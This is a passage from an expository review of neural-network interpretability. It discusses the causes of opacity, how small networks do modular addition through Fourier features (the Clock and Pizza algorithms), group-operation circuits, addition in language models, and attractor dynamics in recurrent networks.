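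| Property | What it means | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Very many parameters | Yes | No |
| Continuity | Values vary smoothly | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | Output isn't proportional to input | No | No |
| Instrumentality | Parameters have no assigned meaning | No | No |
| Incrementality | Training uses small batches of data in sequence | No | Yes, unless the order provably doesn't matter |

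No one can follow a decision tree with a million nested questions, but a person can still calculate any one of its entries from the training data. Nonlinearity alone does not cause opacity, since a ReLU is no harder to understand than a tax that applies only above a threshold. But incremental updates make even a network with two weights training-opaque. Training may have adjusted each weight on thousands of examples, and the result can depend on the order of those examples, which nobody recorded.

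Inference-opacity due to size is opacity from complexity. Training-opacity is mostly about a network's history, and a network with an unknown history may still have a clear mechanism. It is harder to say whether inference-opacity can have any cause other than size. Søgaard found no small model in the literature that was inference-opaque, and hypothesizes that none exist. If that is right, understanding the 432-parameter network only requires more patience, and conceptual opacity isn't a separate problem.

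Søgaard's method is badly suited to detecting missing concepts. To show that instrumentality is harmless, Søgaard imagines a decision tree with a node for mass, calculated from volume and density. This node is easy to understand because physics already has the concept of mass. A fair test would add a combination of inputs that matters for the answer but that nobody has a concept for, and it isn't obvious that the tree would stay transparent. Søgaard can reply that a combination is hard to understand only if it involves many inputs, so the opacity would still come from size. The logistic map makes that reply doubtful, since it has only one input.

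### When the dynamics are the obstacle

Stein and Raidl are also concerned with training. They use "learning opacity" for our lack of understanding of how a network's weights change over time and of the phenomena that result. In its simplest form, one step of training changes weight $w_i$ according to

$$w_i^{(n+1)}=w_i^{(n)}-\epsilon\left(\nabla_w L(w^{(n)})\right)_i$$

where $L$ is the loss, the gradient $\nabla_w L$ gives the direction in which the loss rises most steeply, and $\epsilon$ sets the size of the step. The gradient's entry for one weight can depend on all the other weights, and changing that weight in turn alters the gradient. Stein and Raidl suggest that this feedback is one reason why researchers struggle to find a tractable theory of the weights' paths in realistic networks. They instead have to run the training and generalise from what they observe.

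Training is also sensitive to the starting weights and the data. In a 2015 study that Stein and Raidl cite, a network learned when its starting weights were drawn from one probability distribution but failed to learn when a single parameter of that distribution was changed. In a 2017 study, an invisible change to one training image reversed a network's predictions for 16 of 30 test images. Even experts often can't predict such effects before training.

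Stein and Raidl attribute learning opacity to complex dynamics. Such dynamics don't require many parts, as the logistic map shows, so this isn't quite opacity from complexity as defined above. They conclude that learning opacity results from the structure of the learning process, not from lack of access or human cognitive limits. Removing that structure would change how networks learn, so some of the opacity may be irreducible.

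This last step is weaker than the rest. The logistic map is extremely sensitive to its starting point, yet it can be described exactly in one line. Sensitivity makes prediction hard when measurements are imprecise, as in weather forecasting, but Stein and Raidl stress that researchers know every weight of a network. Their evidence on starting weights also concerns changes to the whole distribution, and they acknowledge that it is debatable whether these changes are small.

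They suggest making progress by coarse-graining, which means describing a system by a few large-scale quantities instead of all its details. For example, two equations for the sizes of predator and prey populations describe how they rise and fall together, even though it is generally impossible to derive a usable formula for every encounter between the animals. To coarse-grain a network's training, researchers would have to find the quantities that correspond to the population sizes, which is a search for concepts.

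### Does knowing the design amount to understanding?

Some researchers deny that neural networks are very mysterious. In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) object to calling networks black boxes, since people designed and built them and know their structure, their purpose, and the function they are supposed to approximate. They grant that we can't always predict or control what networks do, but say this is true of all computational systems, from pendulums to databases. They think that talk of mystery serves to sell artificial intelligence and relies on a loose use of the word "understanding".

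The blogger kripken (2026), whose fields are computer science and neuroscience, replies in detail using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for analysing an information-processing system. The computational level is the task, the algorithmic level is the procedure and the representations it works on, and the implementation level is the physical machinery. According to kripken, Guest and colleagues are right about the computational and implementation levels but leave out the algorithmic level. A player who wants to beat a conventional chess program gains little from knowing that it plays chess and runs on a certain processor. Knowing that the program looks only three moves ahead would help far more, because the player could then prepare a threat that takes four.

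The transformer that Wu and colleagues trained on variable binding is a real example of this. It relied on a shortcut partway through training and largely on a general method later, but its architecture, purpose and target function stayed the same. Everything on Guest and colleagues' list was therefore known throughout, but it isn't enough to determine which method the network was using or which programs it would get wrong.

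Guest and colleagues also ask, in a passage that kripken quotes, why understanding a single unit shouldn't imply understanding many of them. A simple answer comes from the two-neuron network described earlier, where neither neuron computes the distance between $a$ and $b$, but their sum does. Kripken's own comparison is with statistical mechanics, through which physicists learned a great deal about large collections of particles even though they already knew how single particles behave.

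Guest and colleagues accept that we fail to understand one thing, the data compressed inside a network. But data can be compressed in many ways, and the same data can produce different networks. Kripken therefore argues that to understand the compressed data, we need to know the method of compression, which is again an algorithm.

The best defence of Guest and colleagues is to grant that these algorithms are unknown but deny that this is remarkable, since nobody calls undocumented software a mystery. This is a good answer to people who infer from our ignorance that networks might be conscious or beyond human understanding, and kripken agrees that such inferences are unsound. On this defence, all the opacity could still come from complexity, because an unknown algorithm may turn out to use only familiar concepts. The 2-SAT solver, for instance, went through the possible assignments. Kripken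 points out that networks can in principle implement any algorithm, but we can't infer from this which ones training finds, or whether they have short descriptions.

### Can a very large network have a short explanation?

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott accept that there is something to explain but doubt that researchers can explain it mechanistically. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they compare networks to the brain and the weather, which consist of huge numbers of parts with many weak, nonlinear connections, and meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking molecules. Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might be a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which is at least a billion times shorter. If such an explanation existed, they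 say, it would suggest that the model could have been vastly simpler.

A table of all products of two four-digit numbers has 81 million entries, but the rule for long multiplication fits in a paragraph. A network may well contain the equivalent of such a table, because training doesn't reward tidy solutions. An explanation can also be long and still useful. Programmers understand operating systems with the help of long manuals, in which they look up the part they need. The argument that networks are opaque because of their size is stronger for knowledge that follows no rule. The capitals of the world's countries have to be listed one by one, and a model that contains millions of such facts will need a long description however good our concepts are. This is opacity from complexity, but we can still understand how the model stores and retrieves the facts.

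How long an explanation has to be also depends on its purpose. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) note that monitoring or steering a model may require less detail than guaranteeing its behaviour. Hendrycks and Hiscott's more serious objection is that short explanations cover typical cases and tend to leave out exceptions, but AI systems often become dangerous in unusual cases.

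The bracket-counting circuit described earlier is a counterexample, because Gao and colleagues used their explanation of the circuit to predict the model's mistakes. A correct account of a mechanism can reveal exceptions that ordinary testing might miss. But the model was small and trained to be easy to read. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. DeepMind researchers spent months identifying the components involved in one task, and those components performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

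This and similar disappointments have different causes, though Hendrycks and Hiscott take them all as evidence that the whole approach is mistaken. The months spent on Chinchilla suggest a shortage of labour. In a 2021 study of the language model BERT, a neuron seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern disappeared when researchers used a different dataset. More work on that neuron would not have helped if single neurons were the wrong units. Sparse autoencoders are harder to classify. In March 2025, DeepMind researchers said they were giving them lower priority after finding that they were worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest that some concepts may be spread too widely across the network, or that its operations may not rest on concepts people can understand. Only the second would threaten mechanistic interpretability as such,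 and DeepMind's result doesn't show which is correct.

Their alternative is to work from the top down. In representation engineering, which AI Frontiers presents as a promising example, researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to a property such as honesty, then strengthen or suppress those patterns. This can be useful even if nobody knows how the model computes the property, but it assumes that some of what matters in a network corresponds to concepts people have. Meteorologists can ignore individual molecules because they have concepts such as pressure and temperature. The comparison with weather is a good argument against starting with single neurons, but it also suggests that people come to understand large systems by finding suitable concepts for them.

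### Concepts that people might be unable to learn

Suppose that a network's behaviour does have a short description. It might still use concepts that no human can grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write $C_M$ for the set of concepts that a machine uses and $C_H$ for those that humans understand. The machine's unfamiliar concepts are the difference between the two sets:

$$C_M\setminus C_H$$

People could learn some of the missing concepts with effort and good teaching. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the rest alien concepts, meaning that nobody can effectively translate them into human terms. Where alien concepts are important to a network's behaviour, conceptual opacity is permanent.

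The Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that this doesn't happen. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence that contains implicit explanatory knowledge, provided the intelligence belongs to a certain "explanatory complexity class". In its weak form, they can understand most of what is important. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability depends on at least the weak form, but they don't argue that either form is true. They also leave the complexity class for others to define, so it is unclear which systems the principle covers.

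Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a reason to expect that some short description exists. A network that generalises to new inputs must have picked up regularities in its training data, and those regularities allow a description shorter than a list of cases. This argument doesn't apply to answers that the network has simply memorised. A short description also may not be understandable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that compressing a file into a zip archive doesn't obviously help anyone understand its contents.

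The argument that people could understand the description relies on an analogy with computers. Any universal computer can simulate any other, and perhaps some minds can likewise understand any other mind of the same class. Humans might be such minds, given enough time, memory aids and good explanations. But simulating a system isn't the same as understanding it, and the ability to simulate it doesn't guarantee that someone will find the concepts needed to understand it. A person with unlimited paper could carry out every calculation in a language model without finding those concepts, just as they could calculate the logistic map forever without thinking of the angle.

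The history of human concepts is better evidence for optimism. $C_H$ isn't fixed, and people regularly come to understand things they had no words for before. Kripken mentions that humans have learned new chess tactics from the neural network in AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game. Such cases show that people can learn some machine concepts, but not that they can learn most of them. Failing to translate a concept wouldn't show that it can't be learned either, because someone might succeed later. The weak form would be easier to test if researchers agreed on what "most" means, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest measuring the share of variation in behaviour that an explanation accounts for. But an explanation that accounts for a very high share could still miss the rare cases that worry Hendrycks and Hiscott.

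## Fourier analysis and group theory: how networks do modular arithmetic

Modular addition wraps around after a fixed number, as hours do on a clock, so four hours after 10 o'clock is 2 o'clock. In general, $a+b \bmod P$ is the remainder after dividing $a+b$ by $P$. Small networks trained on this task are the best-known case in which researchers came to understand a network by borrowing a mathematical concept, the Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. The transform is two centuries old, and the new idea was to apply it to the weights.

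In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with $P=113$. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 4 comes after 3. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered all of these correctly, but it failed on the other pairs until roughly the 10,000th pass through the data, when its accuracy on them climbed to almost 100%. Researchers call such late generalisation grokking.

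### Addition as rotation

The trained network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by rotating. The number $a$ gets the angle $wa$, where $w=2\pi k/P$ and the whole number $k$ is the frequency. With $k=1$ the numbers go around the circle once, and with $k=2$ they go around twice. The embedding holds the cosine and sine of each angle, and later layers combine them into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

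$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b))=\sin(wa)\cos(wb)+\cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

Each candidate answer $c$ then gets the score

$$\cos(w(a+b-c))=\cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc)+\sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

which is 1 for the right answer and smaller for every other. Sums larger than $P$ need no special treatment, because a full turn changes neither the sine nor the cosine.

Take $P=7$, $a=3$ and $b=6$, so that the right answer is 2. At frequency 1 the two angles are 154.3 and 308.6 degrees. The formulas give −0.22 and 0.97 for the cosine and sine of their sum, which are the coordinates of the number 2 on the circle. The seven candidates score as follows:

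| Candidate $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

With frequency 1 alone, the wrong answers closest to 2 on the circle score 0.62, which is 0.38 below the score of the correct answer, 2. At frequency 2, those wrong answers are no longer next to 2 on the circle, and adding the scores from both frequencies widens the margin to 1.60.

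For $P=113$ a single frequency does much worse, because neighbours on the circle are only 3.2 degrees apart and the best wrong answer scores 0.998. At frequency 14, this wrong answer is off by 8. Nanda and colleagues point out that it scores −0.990 at frequency 35, so adding the scores from the two frequencies easily rules it out.

The number of frequencies needed grows slowly. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, prove that with modulus $n$ and $m$ randomly chosen frequencies, the right answer wins by more than $\delta m$ with probability at least $\rho$ if

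$$m>\frac{2\ln n-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}$$

For $n=113$, six frequencies are enough for a margin above 0.6 with 90% probability. Doubling the modulus raises the bound by only about 0.6 of a frequency. McCracken and colleagues found that the number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

### How Nanda and colleagues tested the account

The embedding table of the network with $P=113$ contains 14,464 numbers. After a Fourier transform, only 6 of the 56 possible frequencies had substantial weight, and later layers made significant use of 5 of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The matrix that maps the 512 MLP neurons to the scores consisted almost entirely of cosines and sines of these five frequencies, with an error below 0.55%. Terms of the form $\cos(w(a+b-c))$ accounted for 95% of the variance in the final scores.

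Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network uses these waves by deleting frequencies. Deleting any one of the five key frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly. Deleting everything except the key frequencies lowered it by 70%, which suggests that the rest was noise. The strongest result came from removing the ten directions for the key frequencies from the MLP activations, which raised the loss from about 0.0000002 to 5.27, worse than guessing at random. Four more networks with different random starting weights behaved the same way, though each used its own set of three or four frequencies.

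The account also showed that the apparently sudden leap in accuracy on new pairs was the end of a gradual process, which the ordinary loss curves had hidden. Nanda and colleagues tracked the loss with only the key frequencies kept (restricted loss) and the loss on the training data with only the key frequencies removed (excluded loss). Until about pass 1,400, removing the key frequencies did not worsen the loss, so the network was memorising. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall because the network was already building the rotation algorithm, although it still failed on new pairs. From then until about pass 14,000, weight decay, a pressure in training towards smaller weights, removed the memorised answers, and accuracy on new pairs rose sharply. However, the researchers could not use these measures to predict when the leap would happen.

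Palumbo and colleagues found the tests of this wave analysis incomplete. The analysis also didn't fully explain how the network computes the products that the trigonometric formulas require, such as $\cos(wa)\cos(wb)$. Attention can supply some of them, because it multiplies an attention weight by the vector it copies, and in two of the network's four heads both factors were waves of the same frequency. But a ReLU doesn't multiply. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) object that Nanda and colleagues had treated the ReLU layer as a black box, and interpret the layer as doing numerical integration, which approximates an integral by a sum of finitely many values.

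To see how this works, take a neuron that adds one wave in $a$ and one in $b$, with phases $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ that shift the waves sideways. Its contribution to the score of candidate $c$ is

$$\cos(wc+\phi_1+\phi_2)\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(wa+\phi_1)+\cos(wb+\phi_2)\big)$$

This looks nothing like the score that the algorithm requires. But averaging it over all possible values of the two phases gives

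$$\frac{4}{3\pi^2}\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

which is the right score times 0.135. Each neuron distorts the wave in its own way, and the distortions cancel across many neurons. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) includes a proof of the corresponding result for networks: *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) shows that if the phases are random, the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows.

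### The Clock and the Pizza

Networks can also use the circle in another way. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call the method of adding angles the Clock. They trained one transformer with ordinary attention and another with constant attention, which can't multiply, both on addition modulo 59. The network with constant attention averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. Their midpoint is

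$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the answers divide the disc into slices like a pizza. The resulting scores are

$$\left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor is small when $a$ and $b$ lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where the slices meet. For example, 4 + 5 and 3 + 6 both equal 2 modulo 7. The Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 in both cases. At frequency 1, the Pizza gives it 0.90 for 4 + 5 but only 0.22 for 3 + 6. At frequency 2, the score for 3 + 6 is 0.90, so combining frequencies has an additional benefit for the Pizza.

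Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time in the network with constant attention. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the network's scores, and the Clock formula explained 75%. They also measured distance irrelevance, which is near 0 if the right answer's score depends only on $a-b$ and near 1 if it doesn't depend on $a-b$. It was 0.17 for this network and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention. As they gradually increased the role of attention, the networks they trained switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock.

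These figures apply only to networks whose embeddings form circles. By the study's strict standard, 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had circular embeddings, as did no more than 12% of those with two to four layers. Some other networks had embeddings that formed lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for future study.

### One algorithm or several?

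According to the universality hypothesis, similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. Many researchers hope this is true because they could then reuse what they learn from one network on the next. The Pizza algorithm seemed to be a counterexample, even on a very simple task.

McCracken and colleagues argue that the methods are versions of one abstract algorithm. They model it on the Chinese remainder theorem, which reconstructs a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 (7 × 13) leaves remainder 3 after division by 7 and remainder 10 after division by 13, it has to be 10. Each remainder leaves a set of candidates, called a coset, and only one number is in both sets. A prime modulus has no factors like 7 and 13, but frequencies can narrow down the answer in a similar way. In the table for modulus 7, frequency 1 gives positive scores to 1, 2 and 3, and frequency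 2 gives them to 2, 5 and 6. Only 2 is in both sets. McCracken and colleagues call these sets approximate cosets.

They tested this on MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, across a wide range of training settings, and found that replacing neurons with fitted waves did not reduce accuracy. With the composite modulus 66, the networks preferred frequencies that produce exact cosets. It remains unexplained why an MLP with one hidden layer and no trained embedding learns all the available frequencies, while adding an embedding or another layer reduces them to a handful.

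The abstract algorithm unifies the earlier accounts partly by leaving out the details on which they differ. The Clock and the Pizza both fit it, but they are weak on different inputs, so predicting a network's errors still requires the lower-level description.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, claim more specifically that the supposed Clock and Pizza networks are nearly the same even at the lower level. They start from the finding that the input to a first-layer neuron is a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$, as in the ReLU formula above. They prove that if the two phases are equal within each neuron, the inputs to all neurons of one frequency lie on a flat disc, which is the Pizza's set of midpoints. If the phases are unrelated, the inputs lie on a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface, in four dimensions, so neither case produces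 the Clock's circle.

Across hundreds of trained networks, the phases were mostly equal with either kind of attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also analyzed a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and found that a disc explained over 99% of the variance within a group of its neurons. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

*Grokking Can Be Steered*, a study of networks trained modulo 31 with several learning rules, seems to point the other way. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports a distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990 for every network, which is even further from the Pizza than the original Clock network was. But the averaging formula shows that both findings could be right. With equal phases, the average over neurons is

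$$\frac{2}{3\pi}\left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

which is the Pizza's score. With unrelated phases the extra factor averages out, and the network produces the Clock's scores without ever forming the Clock's circle in its first layer. The output therefore doesn't determine the mechanism. A good fit can mislead here as well, since the waves of the Clock formula explain 81% of the variance even in artificial data generated by the Pizza formula.

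### Networks that combine permutations

Addition modulo $P$ is an example of a group, which is roughly a set of operations that can follow one another and that can each be undone. Another example is $S_5$, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Here the order of the operations matters, so angles on a circle are not enough. Fourier analysis extends to such groups by replacing each element $x$ with a matrix $\rho(x)$, in such a way that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements:

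$$\rho(x)\rho(y)=\rho(xy)$$

Sets of matrices of this sort that don't split into smaller ones are called the group's irreducible representations. For modular addition, each is essentially a set of rotations at one frequency.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that networks trained on any group multiply these matrices. To score a candidate $z$, the network would compute the trace of $\rho(xyz^{-1})$ (the sum of its diagonal entries), which is largest when $z=xy$. For rotations the trace is $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$, so the proposal includes the algorithm for modular addition as a special case.

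Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same kind of network in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They argue that a neuron detects whether the combined rearrangement belongs to a certain set, such as the rearrangements that move the second object to the fourth place. If the combined rearrangement is outside the set, the neuron raises the scores of the candidates that are also outside it, so the network finds the answer by ruling out alternatives.

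Both groups had identified real properties of individual neurons, according to Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. What they lacked was an account of how the neurons work together. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found that each circuit contains a small set of vectors $\mathcal{B}$ that the matrices merely permute. For rearrangements of four objects, these can be the corners of a tetrahedron. For $S_5$ they can be five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The score of candidate $z$ is

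$$-\sum_{b,b'\in\mathcal{B}} b^{T}\rho(x^{-1}zy^{-1})\,b'\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big(v^{T}(b-b')\big)$$

where $v$ is a fixed vector. If $z$ is the right answer, $\rho(x^{-1}zy^{-1})$ leaves every vector unchanged, and the product in front of the ReLU is largest when $b=b'$. But the ReLU is zero for exactly those terms, so the largest penalties disappear. For some representations, the researchers prove that the right answer always gets the highest score.

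The formula also explains why networks learn one of the two four-dimensional representations of $S_5$ far more often than the other, which was left unexplained in the earlier work. The more common one needs only 5 vectors, and therefore 25 neurons to cover all pairs, while the other needs 10 vectors and 100 neurons.

To compare the explanations, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues converted each into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum for a network's accuracy. A good explanation should give a high guarantee in less time than running the network on every input. They trained 100 networks on $S_5$. The new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them and took about a third of the time needed to check every input. The coset explanation alone guaranteed no accuracy for any network. This isn't strong evidence against it, because the conversion may have set the minimum too low. Interventions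 had been even less decisive, because the ones Stander and colleagues used gave similar results on a network for which the coset explanation could not be right.

For roughly half the networks, the new explanation gave no useful guarantee either. In many of these networks, the researchers then found specific departures from the formula, such as missing pairs of vectors. They could easily have missed these departures without attempting the proofs, because all 100 networks have the properties reported in the two earlier studies.

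### Addition in language models

Language models' representations of numbers contain circles, even though the ordinary addition they learn from text doesn't wrap around. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe these representations as a helix. One component grows steadily with the number, while others trace circles. On a circle with a period of ten, 27 and 37 would have the same angle, so the circle would encode the last digit. They propose that the models add using a version of the Clock, combining the helices of the two numbers into the helix of their sum.

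They tested this with interventions on several models, including Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers also worked when they inserted its values for the remaining 20%. When they shuffled the order of the numbers before fitting, the fitted helix had no causal effect, so the shape isn't flexible enough to fit any ordering. Removing the helix from a layer's activations damaged addition about as much as removing all of the layer's activations. On some other tasks with numbers, the helix captured only part of the information the model needed. These experiments are good evidence that addition depends on the helix, but weaker evidence about how the model combines two helices.

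*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes addition differently, using features from a sparse dictionary to trace computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The paper reports parallel paths, one for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. The last-digit path resembles a lookup table. One feature is active when the two numbers end in 6 and 9, and it promotes answers that end in 5. For 36 + 59, this feature and a rough estimate of the sum are enough to arrive at 95.

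In both accounts, models handle the size of a number and its last digit differently. Neither includes the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying. Consistent with this, Sutter and colleagues found no genuine carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B. The accounts differ on whether the last digit comes from rotating a circle or from looking up a pair of digits.

Part of this disagreement may come from the methods. Fitting a helix assumes waves from the start, whereas a sparse dictionary tends to break a circle into separate features that each cover a small stretch of it. In the modular addition networks, a single neuron responds to certain combinations of $a$ and $b$ and looks like an entry in a lookup table, and the wave appears only across many neurons. A language model's lookup features could similarly be pieces of a rotation, or they could be a real table, since there are only 100 pairs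 of last digits to memorise. The two studies used different models, so comparing their results can't show which explanation is correct.

### Finding the right symmetry

Fourier analysis works on modular addition because the task has a symmetry. Adding 1 to $a$ and subtracting 1 from $b$ leaves the answer unchanged. Other tasks have other symmetries and may need a different transform, and using the wrong one can make a simple network look complicated.

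Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, found that a network trained on modular multiplication used all frequencies equally, and they did not attempt a full interpretation. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the apparent complexity to the choice of transform. Multiplication modulo a prime becomes addition when each nonzero number is replaced by its discrete logarithm, the power to which a fixed base must be raised to produce it. Modulo 7 with base 3, for example, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^5$, which is 5. The logarithms add modulo 6. With a Fourier transform over these logarithms, the embedding uses only a few frequencies, and the neurons fall into clear clusters.

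The network had the same number of weights under both analyses, so it was hard to read because a concept was missing, not because of its size. This is one of the field's clearest cases of conceptual opacity. Mathematicians again already knew the missing concept, and it was fairly easy to find because multiplication modulo a prime is a standard example of a group. The method also extends to other architectures. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports periodic features and trigonometric identities in an image-generating network that learned modular addition from pictures.

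It is much less clear how to extend this approach to other tasks. Language models encode some other quantities along curves too, but a curve is less informative if we don't know which operation the model performs on it. For example, there is no standard list of groups to try when studying how a model continues a story.

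## Curves and trajectories in activation space

Networks that add by rotation represent a number as the angle of a point on a circle, not as a position along a single direction. Some researchers treat this as typical of neural networks. They describe a network by the shapes its activations form or the paths they follow, and regard a description in terms of separate variables as a special case or an approximation.

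### Fixed points and attractors

Researchers studied trajectories first, in recurrent networks, where the hidden state moves through activation space as the network processes its input. *Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2012) used dynamical systems theory to work out what this motion computes. Let $F(x)$ be the velocity of the state $x$ under constant input. A fixed point is a state where $F(x) = 0$. It is an attractor if the state returns to it after any small push, and the network can use an attractor as a memory. It is a saddle if the state returns after small pushes in some directions but moves away after pushes in others.

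Linearisation replaces $F$ near a fixed point $x^*$ with a matrix:

$$F(x^*+\delta)\approx F(x^*)+J\delta$$

The matrix $J$, called the Jacobian, records how much each component of the velocity changes with each component of the state. Its eigenvectors are directions in which a small deviation $\delta$ grows or shrinks without turning. A positive eigenvalue means that the deviation grows, and a negative one means that it dies away. Sussillo and Barak illustrate this with a system of two variables:

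$$\dot{x}_1=(1-x_1^2)\,x_2,\qquad \dot{x}_2=\tfrac{1}{2}x_1-x_2$$

The velocity is zero at (1, 0.5), at (−1, −0.5) and at the origin. At the first two points both eigenvalues are −1, so these are attractors. At the origin the eigenvalues are 0.37 and −1.37, so it is a saddle. A state that starts near the origin ends up at one attractor or the other, depending on the side it starts from. We can therefore tell from three points and their eigenvalues that the system stores one bit.

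Nobody can solve the equations of a network with a thousand neurons by hand. Running the network until it stops moving will find attractors, but not saddles. Sussillo and Barak instead search numerically for minima of

$$q(x)=\tfrac{1}{2}|F(x)|^2$$

starting from many states that the network visits during its task. A minimum where $q$ is zero is a fixed point. One where $q$ is merely small is a slow point, and linearisation often works there too. The last step is to linearise around all these points and infer the computation from how they fit together.

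Sussillo and Barak tried this on a network of 1,000 neurons trained to remember three bits. A brief pulse of +1 or −1 on one of its three inputs sets the matching output, which must keep that value until an opposite pulse arrives. A search from 600 starting states found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of three bits, and most of the others were saddles with a single unstable direction. Sussillo and Barak then varied the strength of a pulse that normally flips a bit. As the pulse got stronger, the state came closer to a saddle between two attractors and then crossed to the other attractor. The saddle, which arose through training, thus acts as a threshold between two memories.

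### A line attractor for sentiment

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied the procedure to language in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*. They trained four types of recurrent network to decide whether a review is positive or negative. In each type they found about 500 approximate fixed points, which lay along a single curve. Transformers have since replaced recurrent networks in most language models, but the study remains a clear example of a computation described as a flow.

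This arrangement is a line attractor. The state returns to the line after a push to the side, but stays at its new position after a push along the line. Words such as "amazing" push the state towards one end, words such as "horrible" push it towards the other, and neutral words hardly move it. The position on the line is therefore a running total of the evidence.

Linearisation shows how long the total lasts. Near a fixed point, the deviation $\Delta h_t$ after the word $x_t$ is approximately

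$$\Delta h_t=J^{\mathrm{rec}}\,\Delta h_{t-1}+J^{\mathrm{inp}}\,x_t$$

This network moves in steps, so an eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $J^{\mathrm{rec}}$ is the factor by which a deviation shrinks with each word. Its time constant, in words, is

$$\tau=\frac{1}{|\ln|\lambda||}$$

With $\lambda=0.999$, $\tau$ is about 1,000, and 84% of a word's effect is left after 175 words, the average length of a Yelp review. With $\lambda=0.9$, almost none of it is left. In the network that Maheswaranathan and colleagues analysed most closely, the slowest direction ran along the line and had a time constant of about 1,000 words. The next two slowest had time constants of about 100 words, and effects along all other directions decayed faster.

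The network essentially counts positive and negative words. A simple model that ignores word order classified 93.4% of Yelp reviews correctly, compared with 95.1% for this network, so counting explains most of its performance but probably not how it handles phrases like "not bad". The linear description also can't replace the network, because its errors, though only about 10% at each step, accumulate over a review and make its classifications much worse. A follow-up, *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020), studied modifiers using an artificial task in which "not" affects the next four words and "extremely" affects only the next one. It again found a line attractor, and linked the two modifiers to additional directions whose effects decay quickly.

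*Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) reports that a network that sorts text into $N$ categories has attractors that form an $(N-1)$-dimensional simplex, which is a line segment for two categories and a triangle for three.

### Transformers and loops

What should count as time is less obvious in a transformer. *Chaos in reason* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of trajectory. A horizontal trajectory follows one layer's activation from each generated token to the next, and a vertical trajectory follows one token's activation through the layers. The vertical trajectory resembles a recurrent network's path, because each layer adds an update to the residual stream. But every layer has its own weights, so a state that one layer leaves unchanged may be far from a fixed point of the next.

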